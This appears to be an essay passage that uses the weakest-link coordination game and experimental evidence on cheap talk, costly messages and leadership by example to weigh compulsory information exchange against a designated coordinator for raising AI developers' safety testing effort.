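# Coordinating AI developers on safety through information sharing or a designated coordinator

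## The weakest-link game and why safety effort can stay low

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and a disaster at one of them could hurt them all. If one company released a system that helped somebody sabotage a power grid, the damage would fall on people who had never dealt with that company, and a government that responded by halting advanced AI development would be unlikely to spare the careful firms. A developer's safety effort is the money and time it spends, and the delay it accepts, to make its systems less likely to cause harm. That effort gives it only limited protection, because it can test for months and still suffer from an accident at a competitor that tested for days.

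Coordination among the developers might help. A rule could require every developer to tell the others what it is doing or plans to do, or a single organisation could recommend a level of safety effort or set one by example. How much either could achieve depends on why safety effort would be low. Economists have a simple model in which it can be low even though nobody wants it to be.

The model is the weakest-link game, which many papers call the minimum-effort game. Each player bears the burden of its own effort, but the lowest effort anyone chooses determines everyone's reward. A common illustration is an island where each family builds its own stretch of sea wall, and water coming over the lowest stretch floods everybody. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) traces the idea to a 1755 passage by Rousseau, in which a group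 can catch a stag only if every hunter does his part, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Whether AI developers are in this position, or in a race where caution means losing the lead, is open to dispute. The weakest-link game is still the right place to begin, because it isolates a difficulty that would remain even if the developers' interests coincided completely.

### The payoffs and the equilibria

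Suppose there are n players, and player i chooses an effort eᵢ between some lowest and some highest level. Its payoff is

a · min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c · eᵢ, with a > c > 0.

Here a is what each player gains when the group's minimum effort rises by one unit, and c is the cost to a player of each unit of its own effort. Because a exceeds c, every player is better off if they all raise their effort by the same amount. Most of what follows depends on the cost ratio c/a.

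Suppose five developers each decide how many months to test a system before release, from one to seven. Each month of testing costs a developer $10 million, and each month that all five complete is worth $20 million to every developer in disasters avoided, so the cost ratio is 0.5. If all five test for seven months, each nets $70 million. If all five test for one month, each nets $10 million.

Suppose that all five have settled on four months. A developer that goes up to five pays another $10 million for no benefit, because the minimum is still four. A developer that goes down to three saves $10 million but loses $20 million because it lowers the minimum. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The same argument holds at every level from one month to seven, and Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of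 costly coordination*, point out that it does not depend on the number of players. Unequal efforts cannot last, because anyone above the minimum is paying for effort that has no effect. A player's best reply is always to match the lowest effort among the others.

All the players prefer equilibria with higher effort, because at a common effort e each earns (a − c) · e, which grows with e. But the lowest effort carries the least risk. A developer that tests for one month earns $10 million whatever the others do, while one that tests for seven months loses $50 million if even one competitor stops at one. It is sensible to choose the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone, and also sensible to choose the effort with the best worst-case payoff, but the first rule selects the highest effort and the second selects the lowest.

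The standard refinements of the equilibrium concept do not determine which effort level the players will choose. Nearly all of them test whether a player would stick to an equilibrium that it already expects the others to play, and in this game every common effort level passes. But the players lack that expectation. Each can know the rules and payoffs perfectly and still doubt what the others will do, which is called strategic uncertainty. When that doubt leads a group to settle on low effort although every member would be better off at high effort, the result is a coordination failure.

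### How confident a player has to be

The doubt can be given a number. Simplify the choice to two levels, low (L) and high (H), and let q be a player's probability that all the others choose high. Going from low to high costs the player c · (H − L) for certain. It brings in a · (H − L) if all the others are high, and nothing otherwise. High effort therefore pays only if q · a is at least c, that is, only if

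q ≥ c/a.

The distance between L and H cancels out, so a developer with a cost ratio of 0.5 needs even odds for a step of six months of testing, just as for a step of one month.

Even odds may sound undemanding. But q is the probability that every one of the others chooses high, and in a larger group there are more ways for that to fail. If each of the n − 1 others chooses high with probability p, independently of the rest, then q equals p multiplied by itself n − 1 times, and the condition becomes

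p ≥ (c/a)^(1/(n−1)).

At a cost ratio of 0.5, a player choosing high effort needs p to be at least 0.5 with one other player, about 0.84 in a game of five, and 0.93 in a game of ten. A developer that thought each of its nine competitors was 90 percent likely to be careful would put the chance that all nine were careful at 39 percent. On these payoffs, it should choose low effort and cut its own testing.

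The other players described by p are making the same calculation. Crawford writes that a player must therefore believe the case for the highest effort is obvious enough that all the others will believe it is obvious to everyone. He adds that such beliefs are self-confirming. If people think high effort is a good bet in small groups but a bad one in large groups, they will act on that belief and see it confirmed.

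The independence assumption makes the large-group numbers worse than they would be if developers tended to make the same choice, say because they read the same news or answer to the same regulator. If the others either all choose high effort or all choose low effort, q equals p and the threshold falls back to c/a for a group of any size. Real developers are presumably somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

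Goeree and Holt use another criterion, which gives a definite prediction without any assumption about p. They select the equilibrium that maximises a potential function, which in this game is one player's reward minus the effort costs of all the players. That equilibrium is the highest effort when n · c/a is below 1 and the lowest when it is above 1. The criterion therefore predicts high effort from two players when c/a is below 0.5, from five when it is below 0.2, and from ten when it is below 0.1. People may not follow these predictions exactly, and Goeree and Holt also analyse a version with random errors. But in both calculations, adding players or raising the cost of effort favours low effort.

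### What happens when people play it

Most later work builds on the experiment reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), whose design Crawford describes in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each received a fixed 60 cents plus 20 cents per unit of the group's minimum effort, and paid 10 cents per unit of their own effort, so the cost ratio was 0.5. Each player would earn $1.30 in a round where everyone chose 7, but only 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got 10 cents. The players could not talk, and after each round they normally learned only the group's minimum.

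First-round choices were widely scattered and then fell fast. Within ten rounds, 72 percent of the subjects had reached the lowest effort. The minimum fell even faster, since one person is enough to set it. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, notes that the minimum was 1 in every round after the third in all seven sessions. This is roughly what the threshold predicts. With 15 players and a cost ratio of 0.5, each player has to be about 95 percent sure that each of the others will choose high effort, and seeing the scattered first-round choices would have destroyed that confidence.

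To check whether the students had simply misunderstood the game, the experimenters cut the cost of effort to zero for some rounds, which made 7 at least as good as any other choice whatever the others did. In the first of these rounds 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 percent did. When the experimenters restored the cost, the same people returned to low effort, with 84 percent at the lowest level within five rounds. So a recent history of near-unanimous high effort did not keep effort high. This is less surprising than it looks, because even a player who expected the 96 percent to carry over would have put the chance that all 14 others chose 7 at only about 56 percent, barely above the 50 percent that the payoffs required to justify choosing 7.

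Pairs behaved quite differently. With the payoff table unchanged and the same partner in every round, 90 percent of the subjects reached the highest effort within seven rounds, and Weber counts 12 of the 14 fixed pairs at the best equilibrium. When the experimenters changed the partners each round, effort varied without any clear trend, so small group size alone was evidently not enough to produce high effort. In a fixed pair, a player can accept a lower payoff now by choosing high effort, in the hope that the partner will raise theirs later. Crawford thinks subjects tried to influence later play only in the fixed pairs.

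The number of AI developers falls between two and fifteen, so results for groups of intermediate size are relevant. Weber collected results from several studies of seven-level versions of the game and compared the minimum in the fifth round. The minimum was 7 in 86 percent of the 37 pairs but in only 18 percent of the 27 groups of three, and 37 percent of the groups of three were already at 1. None of the ten groups of six was above 3, and eight of them were at 1. Every group of eight or more was at 1. The minimum therefore drops sharply even in small groups, and a field of five or six developers would also have a low minimum if they played as these students did, without talking and with little information beyond the last result.

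Groups struggle to return to high effort because no player gains by raising effort alone. In the experiments that Weber reviews, large groups that had reached the bottom did not raise their minimum again, although changing the incentives helped in a few studies with seven or eight players. Crawford illustrates the problem with a game that has two effort levels. Everyone earns 2 if all choose high, a player who chooses low always earns 1, and a player who chooses high while anyone else chooses low earns 0. When players meet in random pairs, the expected payoff of high effort declines gradually as low effort spreads, and high effort remains the better choice until half the population has chosen low. When the whole population plays one game together, a single low player cuts the payoff of high effort from 2 to 0.

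A fuller record of past efforts may not be enough by itself to raise effort. In a few sessions, van Huyck and colleagues announced every player's effort after each round instead of only the minimum, and Crawford takes their comparison to suggest that this made little difference. The evidence is thin, and it comes from anonymous players who learned what others had done but nothing about what they would do next.

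Weber's own experiment gives more reason to think that information can help. He started with two players, who coordinate easily, and added others on a schedule everyone knew until there were twelve. In some sessions the newcomers had watched the group's minimum in all the earlier rounds, and everyone knew they had. In others the newcomers knew nothing about those rounds. Several groups with informed newcomers kept their minimum above 1 at full size, some of them at 7. No group with uninformed newcomers did so, and neither did any of the five groups that began with twelve. The payoffs and final group size were the same throughout, but the groups differed in what players knew about one another and in whether that was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, knew that the others knew it, and so on. The AI industry cannot be grown again from two firms, but the finding suggests that the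 right shared knowledge can keep a large group at high effort.

### What the cost of effort does

Every common effort level is an equilibrium for any c between zero and a, so the equilibria alone would suggest that the cost of effort makes no difference. The confidence threshold, however, implies that it should matter a good deal.

Myung and Romero (2013) tested this in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game* with 60 students in groups of four. Each group played a block of 15 rounds at one of five effort costs. There were five blocks, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups and reassigned the costs between blocks. Players again chose an effort from 1 to 7 and learned only their group's minimum. The table compares the average effort in the last five rounds with the threshold for four players from the formula above.

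| Cost ratio c/a | Required p, four players | Average effort, all blocks | Average effort, last three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 4.92 | 4.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 4.46 | 3.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Effort falls most between ratios of 0.5 and 0.9. At the high ratios it collapses almost completely, and it does not improve as players gain experience. In the top row, effort cost only a twentieth of what it could bring in, yet the average was still below 5. Individual efforts at that cost varied widely, but 86 percent of choices in the last five rounds were best replies to the rest of the group, so the average probably mixes groups that settled near the top with groups that settled near the bottom. A low cost of effort seems to make success more likely without ensuring it.

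Goeree and Holt found the same dependence on cost in pairs of strangers. Efforts started near the middle of the range whether the cost ratio was one quarter or three quarters, but they had clearly diverged between the two conditions by the fifth round. This suggests that making safety effort cheaper for AI developers, for example through testing tools they can all use, reduces the confidence each needs in the others.

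Myung and Romero also report that groups settled faster when effort was expensive. Average earnings were even slightly higher at a cost ratio of 0.99 than at 0.95, because players gave up sooner and wasted less on effort that nobody matched. The difference is small and not statistically significant over all 15 rounds. The 60 observations at each cost also come from only 15 groups, whose members were reacting to one another, so the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. The mechanism is still plausible, and it suggests that a coordination attempt that raises only some developers' effort can be worse than no attempt, since those developers spend more without raising the minimum.

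### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

In the weakest-link game, no developer can gain by shirking while the others work, because shirking lowers its own reward. This separates the game from the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to describe safety among competing developers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The weakest-link game would have the same problem if the reward depended on average effort instead of the minimum. A developer that raised its effort by one unit would then give up c and get back only a/n, and if a/n is less than c, low effort would be its best choice whatever it believed about the others. All the developers would still gain if all chose high effort, but each would prefer to leave the effort to the others. Trust can't solve that problem, so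 the players would need penalties or an enforced contract. Weber points out that in the weakest-link game the efficient outcome is itself an equilibrium, so this incentive problem is absent. An encyclopedia entry, *Coordination Failure*, likewise attributes the bad outcome to strategic uncertainty rather than a conflict of interest, and adds that no player can escape it alone because the players have to move together. An agreement to choose high effort in this game would need no enforcement, provided that each party expected the others to keep it.

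### Two remedies

The remedies therefore leave a and c unchanged and try to change expectations. Compulsory exchange requires every developer to send the others specified information, before or after it chooses its safety effort. This should change p, a developer's estimate of each of its competitors. A company that has seen four rivals' testing plans can base its estimate on them instead of guessing. Since the rule binds everyone, the company also knows that its rivals have seen its own plan and one another's.

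The alternative is to designate a coordinator, a developer or outside body that the others are supposed to follow. The coordinator may only recommend a level of effort, or it may be a player itself and visibly choose its own level before the others do. Its purpose is to give all the followers the same expectation about which level the others will choose. If a developer comes to believe that its competitors will either all follow the coordinator or all ignore it, it no longer has to multiply together a separate probability for each of them. It only has to estimate q, the probability that they all choose high effort together.

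## The case for compulsory exchange of information

A developer that doubts its competitors could ask them what they plan to do. Suppose the five developers with a cost ratio of 0.5, who each needed to be about 84 percent sure of every competitor, start out only 70 percent sure. The chance that all four others are careful is then 24 percent, which is too low to make caution worthwhile. Now suppose a rule requires all five to announce their testing plans, and all five announce seven months. If each developer expects a competitor to keep that promise nine times in ten, the chance that all four others keep it is 66 percent, which is high enough to make caution worthwhile.

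The exchange has to be nearly complete to have this effect. If two of the four competitors say nothing, and the developer's confidence in each of them stays at 70 percent, the chance that all four are careful is about 40 percent and low effort is again the better choice. The core argument for compulsion is that a player in a weakest-link game needs to hear from everybody. An exchange can also usefully lower effort. If one competitor announces only three months, the others can stop at three and each save $40 million that would have been wasted.

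### Announcements and reports

A rule could require developers to announce the effort they intend to make or to report the effort they have already made. Announcements address the main uncertainty, which is what the other developers will do next, but they are cheap talk in the game theory sense, since a developer can make them freely and isn't bound by them. An auditor can check reports, but past effort is only a guide to what a developer will do next. A developer also learns more from individual reports than from the group's minimum effort alone. If it knows only that the shortest testing period was one month, it cannot tell whether it has one careless competitor or four.

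Reports alone did little in van Huyck and colleagues' sessions, and a later experiment suggests the same. In Fehr (2011), *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, members of six-person groups saw everyone's effort after each period, but without messages the groups' minimum effort still tended to fall. Fehr mentions that the results were no different in control sessions where players did not see individual efforts.

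These players could change their effort freely between rounds, so a high effort in one round didn't commit them to a high effort in the next. A developer that has hired a large testing team can't reverse course as easily, and a verified report that it has already finished seven months of testing on an unreleased system would remove any doubt about its effort on that system. Reports may therefore be more useful in industry than in these experiments. They could also expose developers that break their promises. But most of the evidence for exchange comes from announcements, and people may lie in announcements.

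### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave this worry a precise form in 1990. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reproduces his example, in which two players each choose low or high effort. They earn 7 each if both choose low and 9 each if both choose high. If they choose differently, the low player earns 8 and the high player earns nothing. A player who has decided on low effort wants the other to choose high, because that raises the first player's payoff from 7 to 8. Players would therefore announce high effort whatever they planned to do. Aumann concluded that an agreement to choose high "conveys no information about what the players will do".

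Economists call an announcement self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the others believed it, and self-signalling if the sender wants the others to believe it only when it is true. In Aumann's game, an announcement of high effort is self-committing, because high effort is the best reply to a partner who believes the message and chooses high effort. But it is not self-signalling, and Aumann argues that being self-committing is not enough to make an announcement credible.

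The objection applies to the weakest-link game, though less strongly. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, point out that a player who intends to choose 4 would announce 7 if this brought everyone else up to 7. But a player who intends to choose the lowest effort sets the minimum, so it gains nothing from the others' effort and has no reason to deceive them. Aumann's payoffs fit better if a careless developer also benefits from its competitors' caution. That seems likely, since every accident they avoid is one fewer that could get the whole industry shut down.

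Charness tested the objection with students in Barcelona, using payoffs like Aumann's. In each pair, one player marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, and the other read it before choosing. The experimenter changed the pairs in each of ten periods. In one condition, the senders had to make their own choice before writing the message. In another, the players played a prisoner's dilemma instead.

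| Condition | Senders who announced high | Of these, senders who chose high | Pairs in which both chose high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, then choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| No message | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When the message came first, senders nearly always kept their word and receivers nearly always believed them. It seems to have been enough that these promises were self-committing, meaning that a sender who was believed did best by keeping the promise. Simple honesty can't explain the result, because senders in the prisoner's dilemma broke their promises nine times in ten.

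The order of message and choice made a large difference, although it does not affect the payoffs. The economist Joseph Farrell had predicted this because he thought Aumann's criticism was compelling only if a player settles on a move before choosing the message. In Charness's reversed condition, where players chose their move first, every announcement of high effort was true in one group and almost none was in another. The most cautious statistical test found no significant difference between this condition and having no messages. A rule on announcements should therefore have developers state their plans early. Once a developer has fixed its release date, its competitors have more reason to treat its statements about safety as self-serving, and a report that somebody can check would be more useful to them.

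Messages in Charness's experiment went in only one direction, whereas a compulsory exchange would require everyone to send them. He describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both members of a pair sent messages, and its results gave Aumann's objection much stronger support. With Aumann-like payoffs, players announced high effort 81 percent of the time but chose it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. Even after both had announced high effort, players chose it only half the time. Clark, Kay and Sefton also tested payoffs under which a low-effort player earns the same amount whatever the other does, which makes the game a weakest-link game with two players and two effort levels. With those payoffs, players chose high effort 96 percent of the time after both had announced it.

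Two-way messages worked well when a careless player had nothing to gain from the other's care, but much less well when it did. Charness used Clark and colleagues' payoffs with one-way messages, and both players chose high effort in 84 percent of pairs. He suggests several possible reasons why his results differed from theirs, including that simultaneous messages are harder to interpret and that people may trust a handwritten slip more than a computer message, but he does not claim to have settled the question.

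### When every player has to send a message

Blume and Ortmann come closest to testing compulsory announcements among several players. They put students in groups of nine and used van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, with a cost ratio of 0.5. In each of eight rounds, every player had to send a number from 1 to 7, which the instructions described as a way to indicate planned effort. Players then saw how many of them had sent each number, and each chose an effort level. Afterwards they learned only the group's minimum effort and their own payoff. Blume and Ortmann ran eight sessions with messages and four without.

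A majority was choosing 7 at the end of six of the eight sessions with messages and none of the four without them. With so few sessions, a gap this large would occur about 6 percent of the time even if messages had no effect, but the result without messages agrees with many earlier experiments.

Earnings are a better measure of success in a weakest-link game than a majority choosing 7, which is a lenient standard. A player who always chose 1 was sure of $5.60 over the eight rounds, while each member of a group that always chose 7 would earn $10.40. The sessions without messages averaged between $4.23 and $4.90, less than players could have guaranteed themselves by always choosing 1. Six of the sessions with messages averaged more than $7, and one reached the full $10.40. The other two averaged $4.72 and $3.90, the latter being the lowest of any session, with or without messages. Messages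 therefore made success much more likely but did not guarantee it.

Messages mattered mainly after the first round, in which about 80 percent of players chose 7 with or without them. In three of the four sessions without messages, one player chose 1 at the start and the group's effort quickly fell. A group with messages can announce 7 again after a disappointing round, and Blume and Ortmann suggest that players used the messages partly to negotiate. This would explain why the full benefit took several rounds to appear. A single round of announcements before a single irreversible decision might help much less.

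The promises also had to become more reliable than they were at first. Of the players who announced 7 in the first round, 86 percent chose it. If eight competitors each kept their word with that probability, independently, all eight would do so only about 30 percent of the time, too rarely to justify high effort at these payoffs. In the two sessions that failed, many players kept announcing 7 and choosing less, until the messages had lost much of their meaning. Others announced the lowest effort and then chose it. Blume and Ortmann think these players may not have wanted to mislead anyone.

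The same experimenters ran a version in which the reward depended on the group's median effort. In that game an exaggerated announcement can hurt the person who makes it, so messages are closer to self-signalling. Messages raised the number of successful sessions from two of eight to seven of eight. They helped at least as much in the weakest-link game, which suggests that Aumann's objection is not a serious obstacle when players share an interest in high effort and can talk repeatedly.

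### Why sending cannot simply be left to choice

Blume and Ortmann's players had to send messages, and sending them was free. A real disclosure takes staff time and legal review, and it may give away something about the developer's systems. If disclosure is optional, each developer will weigh these burdens against the chance that its own message changes what the others do.

Let G be what a player gains from successful coordination and k the cost of a message, with k smaller than G. Suppose first that a single message is enough to bring everyone to high effort. A player who sends one earns G − k for certain. A player who stays silent earns G unless all the others are silent too. If each of n players stays silent with probability s, the two options are equally good when

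s^(n−1) = k/G.

Each player wants a message sent but would prefer that somebody else send it. If sending a message uses up a quarter of the sender's gain, then with two players, each stays silent a quarter of the time, and both are silent about 6 percent of the time. With five players, each stays silent 71 percent of the time, and nobody sends a message about 18 percent of the time.

If success requires a message from every player, nobody can leave the job to others. But sending is then worthwhile only for a player who believes the probability that all the others will send is at least k/G. The players are therefore in another weakest-link game, this time over messages. The threshold is lower if sending a message is much less burdensome than the safety effort itself, but players still have the same doubts about whether the others will act.

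Andersson and Holm (2013), in *Speech Is Silver, Silence Is Golden*, observed players waiting for each other to pay for a message. Pairs of students at Lund University had to enter different markets, a coordination problem that one message can solve, and they could chat for 90 seconds beforehand. When chatting was free, the first message came after 2 to 7 seconds on average, and both players wrote in at least 98 percent of pairs. When a player's first message carried a fee, the average wait was 34 to 42 seconds, and both wrote in fewer than half the pairs. One player jokingly congratulated his partner on getting him to pay too. At least one player still wrote in at least 96 percent of pairs, so the players lost fairly little by waiting. The missing replies would matter more in a larger group that needs to hear from everyone.

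Kriss, Blume and Weber (2016), in *Coordination with decentralized costly communication*, studied voluntary messages in nine-player weakest-link games. They compared possible company policies that differed in how much choice employees had about sending messages and in who paid for them. Even a small cost to employees sharply reduced message use. When employees paid only a small share of the cost, message use recovered and efficient coordination became more frequent. According to Andersson and Holm, some players in this experiment said in a questionnaire that they stayed silent to leave the expense to others, while some said they thought messages were unnecessary because the best choice was obvious.

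Compulsion has a clearer advantage in a theoretical model from Dietrichson and Jochem (2014), *Organizational coordination and costly communication with boundedly rational agents*. Players in the model look only at the previous round, choose what seems best for the next one, and occasionally make mistakes or experiment. When messages are optional and sending one reduces the sender's payoff, the group spends most of its time in the long run at the lowest effort, for a wide range of payoffs. Simulations also reach this outcome quickly. When every player has to send a message, the group spends most of its time at the highest effort. Compulsion works in this model because players no longer decide whether sending a message is worth the reduction in their payoff.

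But people do not always communicate too little. Wilson's *Costly Communication in Groups* also predicts too little exchange because of free riding, but its experimental subjects sent more than the theory predicted when costs were high, and they benefited from it less than they should have. Kriss and colleagues recommend subsidizing most but not all of the cost of communication under certain conditions. A regulator could similarly subsidize disclosure by paying for the audits or supplying a standard form. This would get more developers to take part, but coordination in a weakest-link game requires nearly all of them.

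### What players can infer from silence

The best evidence against compulsion comes from a two-player experiment in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016). In it, 250 people played 40 periods in changing pairs. Low effort always earned 800 points. High effort earned 1,000 if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each player could send a message announcing low or high effort, at a price the experimenters varied, or send none.

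| Cost of a message | Players announcing high | Players choosing high | Players choosing high when neither sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages unavailable | – | 42% | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% | Very few cases |
| 10 points | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| 100 points | 11% | 76% | 72% |
| 300 points | 5% | 28% | 23% |

Charging players 10 points for messages, a twentieth of the gain from coordination, eliminated most messages. Players still chose high effort almost as often as when messages were free. They did so from the first period, so they had not needed to build trust through messages first.

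Blume and colleagues explain this by forward induction, which means working out what people intend from the options they have passed up. Suppose Ann and Bob both expect silence followed by low effort, which would earn them 800 points each. If Bob unexpectedly pays 10 points to announce high effort, Ann can see that choosing low would then leave him with 790, less than he could have had by staying silent. His payment makes sense only if he means to choose high and expects her to follow, which would earn him 990. Ann should therefore choose high as well. Since either player could escape low effort this way for 10 points, the expectation of low effort can't last. An expectation of silence followed by high effort can last, because a message would only reduce a player's earnings. Ann can thus take Bob's silence to mean that he thinks a message is unnecessary.

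The same reasoning explains why high effort collapsed when a message cost 300 points. Even a successful message would have left the sender with 700, less than the 800 guaranteed by the safe choice, so nobody had a reason to pay and others could infer nothing from silence. Blume and colleagues considered several other explanations, including learning over time, and found none that fitted the data as well.

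If only two developers mattered, an easy and reliable way to message each other might be enough, and an obligation to use it would add a burden for little benefit. The argument weakens with more developers. Bob's costly message may convince Ann that he will choose high, but she also needs to know how Carol and Dan have interpreted it. Blume and colleagues suspect that their result does not extend beyond pairs, and report that infrequent messages did more damage in the nine-player games. Silence is informative only if everyone knows that the others could easily have sent a message. A developer whose lawyers forbid it to discuss its plans would be silent whether or not it was careful.

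Even when messages were free, but optional, three of the 30 players rarely or never announced high effort, one of them because he had trouble seeing the screen. Pairs could usually cope with this, because it affected only the player's current partner. But a group of nine drawn at random from the 30 would include at least one of the three about two-thirds of the time.

### Whether groups choose to communicate

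Fehr's experiment gives some reason to doubt that developers would set up an exchange themselves, even if it were useful. Students in Berlin first played a weakest-link game in groups of three, with a cost ratio of 0.625. After ten periods Fehr merged the groups into groups of six, usually combining one with a better record and one with a worse record, and told each side the other's most recent minimum. Some merged groups had no messages, and some had free messages before every period. In the rest, members voted on whether to have messages at a price of 20 points per person per period, and the vote of one randomly drawn member decided. Players could earn at most 320 points in a period before paying for messages.

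Only 49 of the 96 voters wanted to communicate. Of the players whose last effort before the merger was below the median, 69 percent voted for messages, compared with 36 percent of those above it. Players from successful groups seem to have expected their success to continue. In groups without messages, most of these players maintained or raised their effort after the merger, although they knew that their new partners had done worse, but most of the groups still ended up with low effort. When Fehr let some groups vote again, only 28 percent of members of unsuccessful groups wanted messages, and none of those groups got them.

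Groups that chose to pay for messages earned an average of 281 points per period after the fee. Groups that voted messages down earned 220, hardly more than the 210 earned by groups that never had the option. The players who refused to communicate thus gave up a good deal. If developers reason the same way, those with the best safety records may be the least interested in exchanging information, and a voluntary scheme would lose participants whose announcements would reassure the others.

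The results for imposed messages are less favourable to compulsion. Groups that received free messages without a vote earned 254 points, less than groups that had chosen to pay for them. Their announcements were less truthful at first (69 percent against 78 percent), and they took several periods to reach the coordination that the paying groups achieved almost at once. Compulsion includes players who would have refused, but it cannot make them take the announcements seriously from the start. The votes split nearly evenly, so a group facing the vote could expect about 250 points on average, only slightly less than a group given free messages, even though groups that voted yes had to pay. The paying groups were also somewhat more likely to contain people who wanted messages, which may account for part of their success.

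## The case for a designated coordinator

Compulsory exchange leaves each developer with several announcements to interpret. Suppose three of five developers announce seven months of testing, one announces five and one announces three. The other four can't tell whether to settle on three months, which looks sensible, because the developer that announced it might go up to five after reading their announcements. A coordinator would replace the five numbers with one, so each developer would only have to judge whether the others will go along with it.

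### Why one message may be enough

A nonbinding recommendation can work by creating a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. When a coordinator recommends a number, all the developers hear it, and no other number has the same standing.

Take again the five developers who are each 70 percent sure of every competitor, and so only 24 percent sure that all four are careful, when caution needs 50. Now an organisation recommends seven months. Let r be the probability, in a developer's eyes, that all the others follow the recommendation, and suppose that otherwise they behave as they would have done without it. The probability that all the others are careful becomes

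q = r + (1 − r) · pⁿ⁻¹.

With p at 0.7 and n at five, q reaches 0.5 when r is about 0.34, so a recommendation can make caution worthwhile even if each developer thinks it will probably fail. Separate announcements would require each developer to be about 84 percent sure of every competitor's promise. The recommendation requires less confidence because the formula assumes that the other developers respond to it together. That assumption is generous, and a single developer known to ignore all recommendations would reduce both r and q to zero.

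A single message also takes less work. If five developers each send their plans to the other four, they have 20 documents to write and read, while a coordinator has to reach at most five developers. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013) mention in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* that announcements by every player may be "unwieldy in large groups". Designating the sender also ends the waiting when each player hopes somebody else will pay for the message. A player who knows that nobody else can send it gains by sending it and gets nothing by staying silent.

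The other developers can also keep their plans confidential, but the coordinator may then recommend seven months without knowing that one of them can manage only three.

### Who the coordinator could be

A recommending leader only suggests an effort level. If it is one of the players, it then chooses its own effort at the same time as everyone else. For example, an AI company could propose a testing period for the whole industry before anyone, including itself, had started testing. The followers would have to wonder whether the company and the other followers would keep to the proposal.

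A first-mover leader chooses its effort before the others do, and they can see its choice. A company would be in this position if it had completed seven months of testing and let an auditor confirm that it had. Its competitors would then know its effort but would still have to guess one another's.

An outside body, such as a regulator or a standards organisation, has no systems to test, so it can't set an example. After it makes a recommendation, developers are still as uncertain about what the leading company will do as they are about the rest. But it also can't save money by cutting corners while persuading others to be careful. Some outside bodies can also pay for part of the effort they recommend. Whether developers would believe any of these coordinators depends on its interests and record.

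### Solving the first-mover game

With two players, the coordination problem disappears if one moves first and the other sees its choice. A player's best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others, so if the leader chooses effort L, the follower also chooses L. The leader can predict this, so it expects to earn (a − c) · L and chooses the highest effort available. In the testing example, both companies test for seven months and earn $70 million each. The follower doesn't have to guess what the leader will do, and the leader only has to trust the follower to act in its own interest.

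With three or more players, there are at least two followers, and they choose simultaneously. If they all choose the same effort, no higher than the leader's level L, none of them gains by changing it alone, just as in the weakest-link game without a leader. Every level from the lowest up to L is therefore an equilibrium among the followers. The leader's choice limits how much effort they make in equilibrium, but they can still get stuck at the lowest level.

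The leader's best choice then depends on how it expects the followers to respond. If it expects them to match whatever it does, it should choose the highest effort. If it expects them to test for one month regardless, it should test for one month too. Neither expectation is irrational, so the developers can still end up at any common effort level. The leader may even test for longer than the followers. Suppose it expects them to test for six months if it tests for seven, but for only one month if it tests for less. Testing for seven months earns it $50 million and testing for one earns it $10 million, so it tests for seven even though the extra month is wasted.

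The leader's example does make high effort easier to justify. A follower now has n − 2 other players to worry about instead of n − 1, so if they act independently it needs

p ≥ (c/a)^(1/(n−2)).

When one of five developers visibly moves first and the cost ratio is 0.5, the confidence a follower needs in each of the others falls from 84 to 79 percent. Goeree and Holt's criterion, applied to the followers alone, predicts high effort when the cost ratio is below 0.25, compared with 0.2 when nobody leads. By these measures, a visible first move helps about as much as having one fewer developer, so it removes the follower's uncertainty in a game of two but makes little difference in a game of ten.

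The larger benefit, if there is one, comes from followers expecting each other to treat the leader's example as a signal. In the calculation with r, where everyone else is 70 percent reliable, a first mover lowers the required chance of a joint response from 34 to 24 percent. Going first does not reduce the leader's own uncertainty, as Cartwright and colleagues point out, because the leader has to commit while all n − 1 followers can still decide not to follow.

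Followers could avoid the remaining problem by moving one at a time, each seeing all the earlier choices. The last player would match the lowest effort so far. Knowing this, each earlier follower would do the same, so the leader could safely choose the highest effort however many players there were. AI developers might approximate this if they released systems in turn and each published audited test results before release. The earlier choices would have to be visible, because the order of moves had only a weak effect when Weber, Camerer and Knez (1996) varied it in weakest-link games without letting later players see earlier choices.

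### Leading by example in groups of four

Cartwright and colleagues tested first-mover leadership with 108 participants at the University of Kent. They used van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, with efforts from 1 to 7 and a cost ratio of 0.5. Most participants played three versions of the game, each for ten rounds in a new group of four. In one, everyone chose at the same time. In another, the computer picked a leader at random, and the other three saw the leader's choice before making their own. In the third, whoever chose first became the leader. Twelve participants played only in groups of three without a leader. After each round, players learned their earnings and the group's minimum effort.

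A player who always chose 1 was sure of 0.70 a round, and everyone would have earned 1.30 if all had chosen 7.

| Version | Average earnings, all rounds | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Four players, random leader | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Three players, no leader | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

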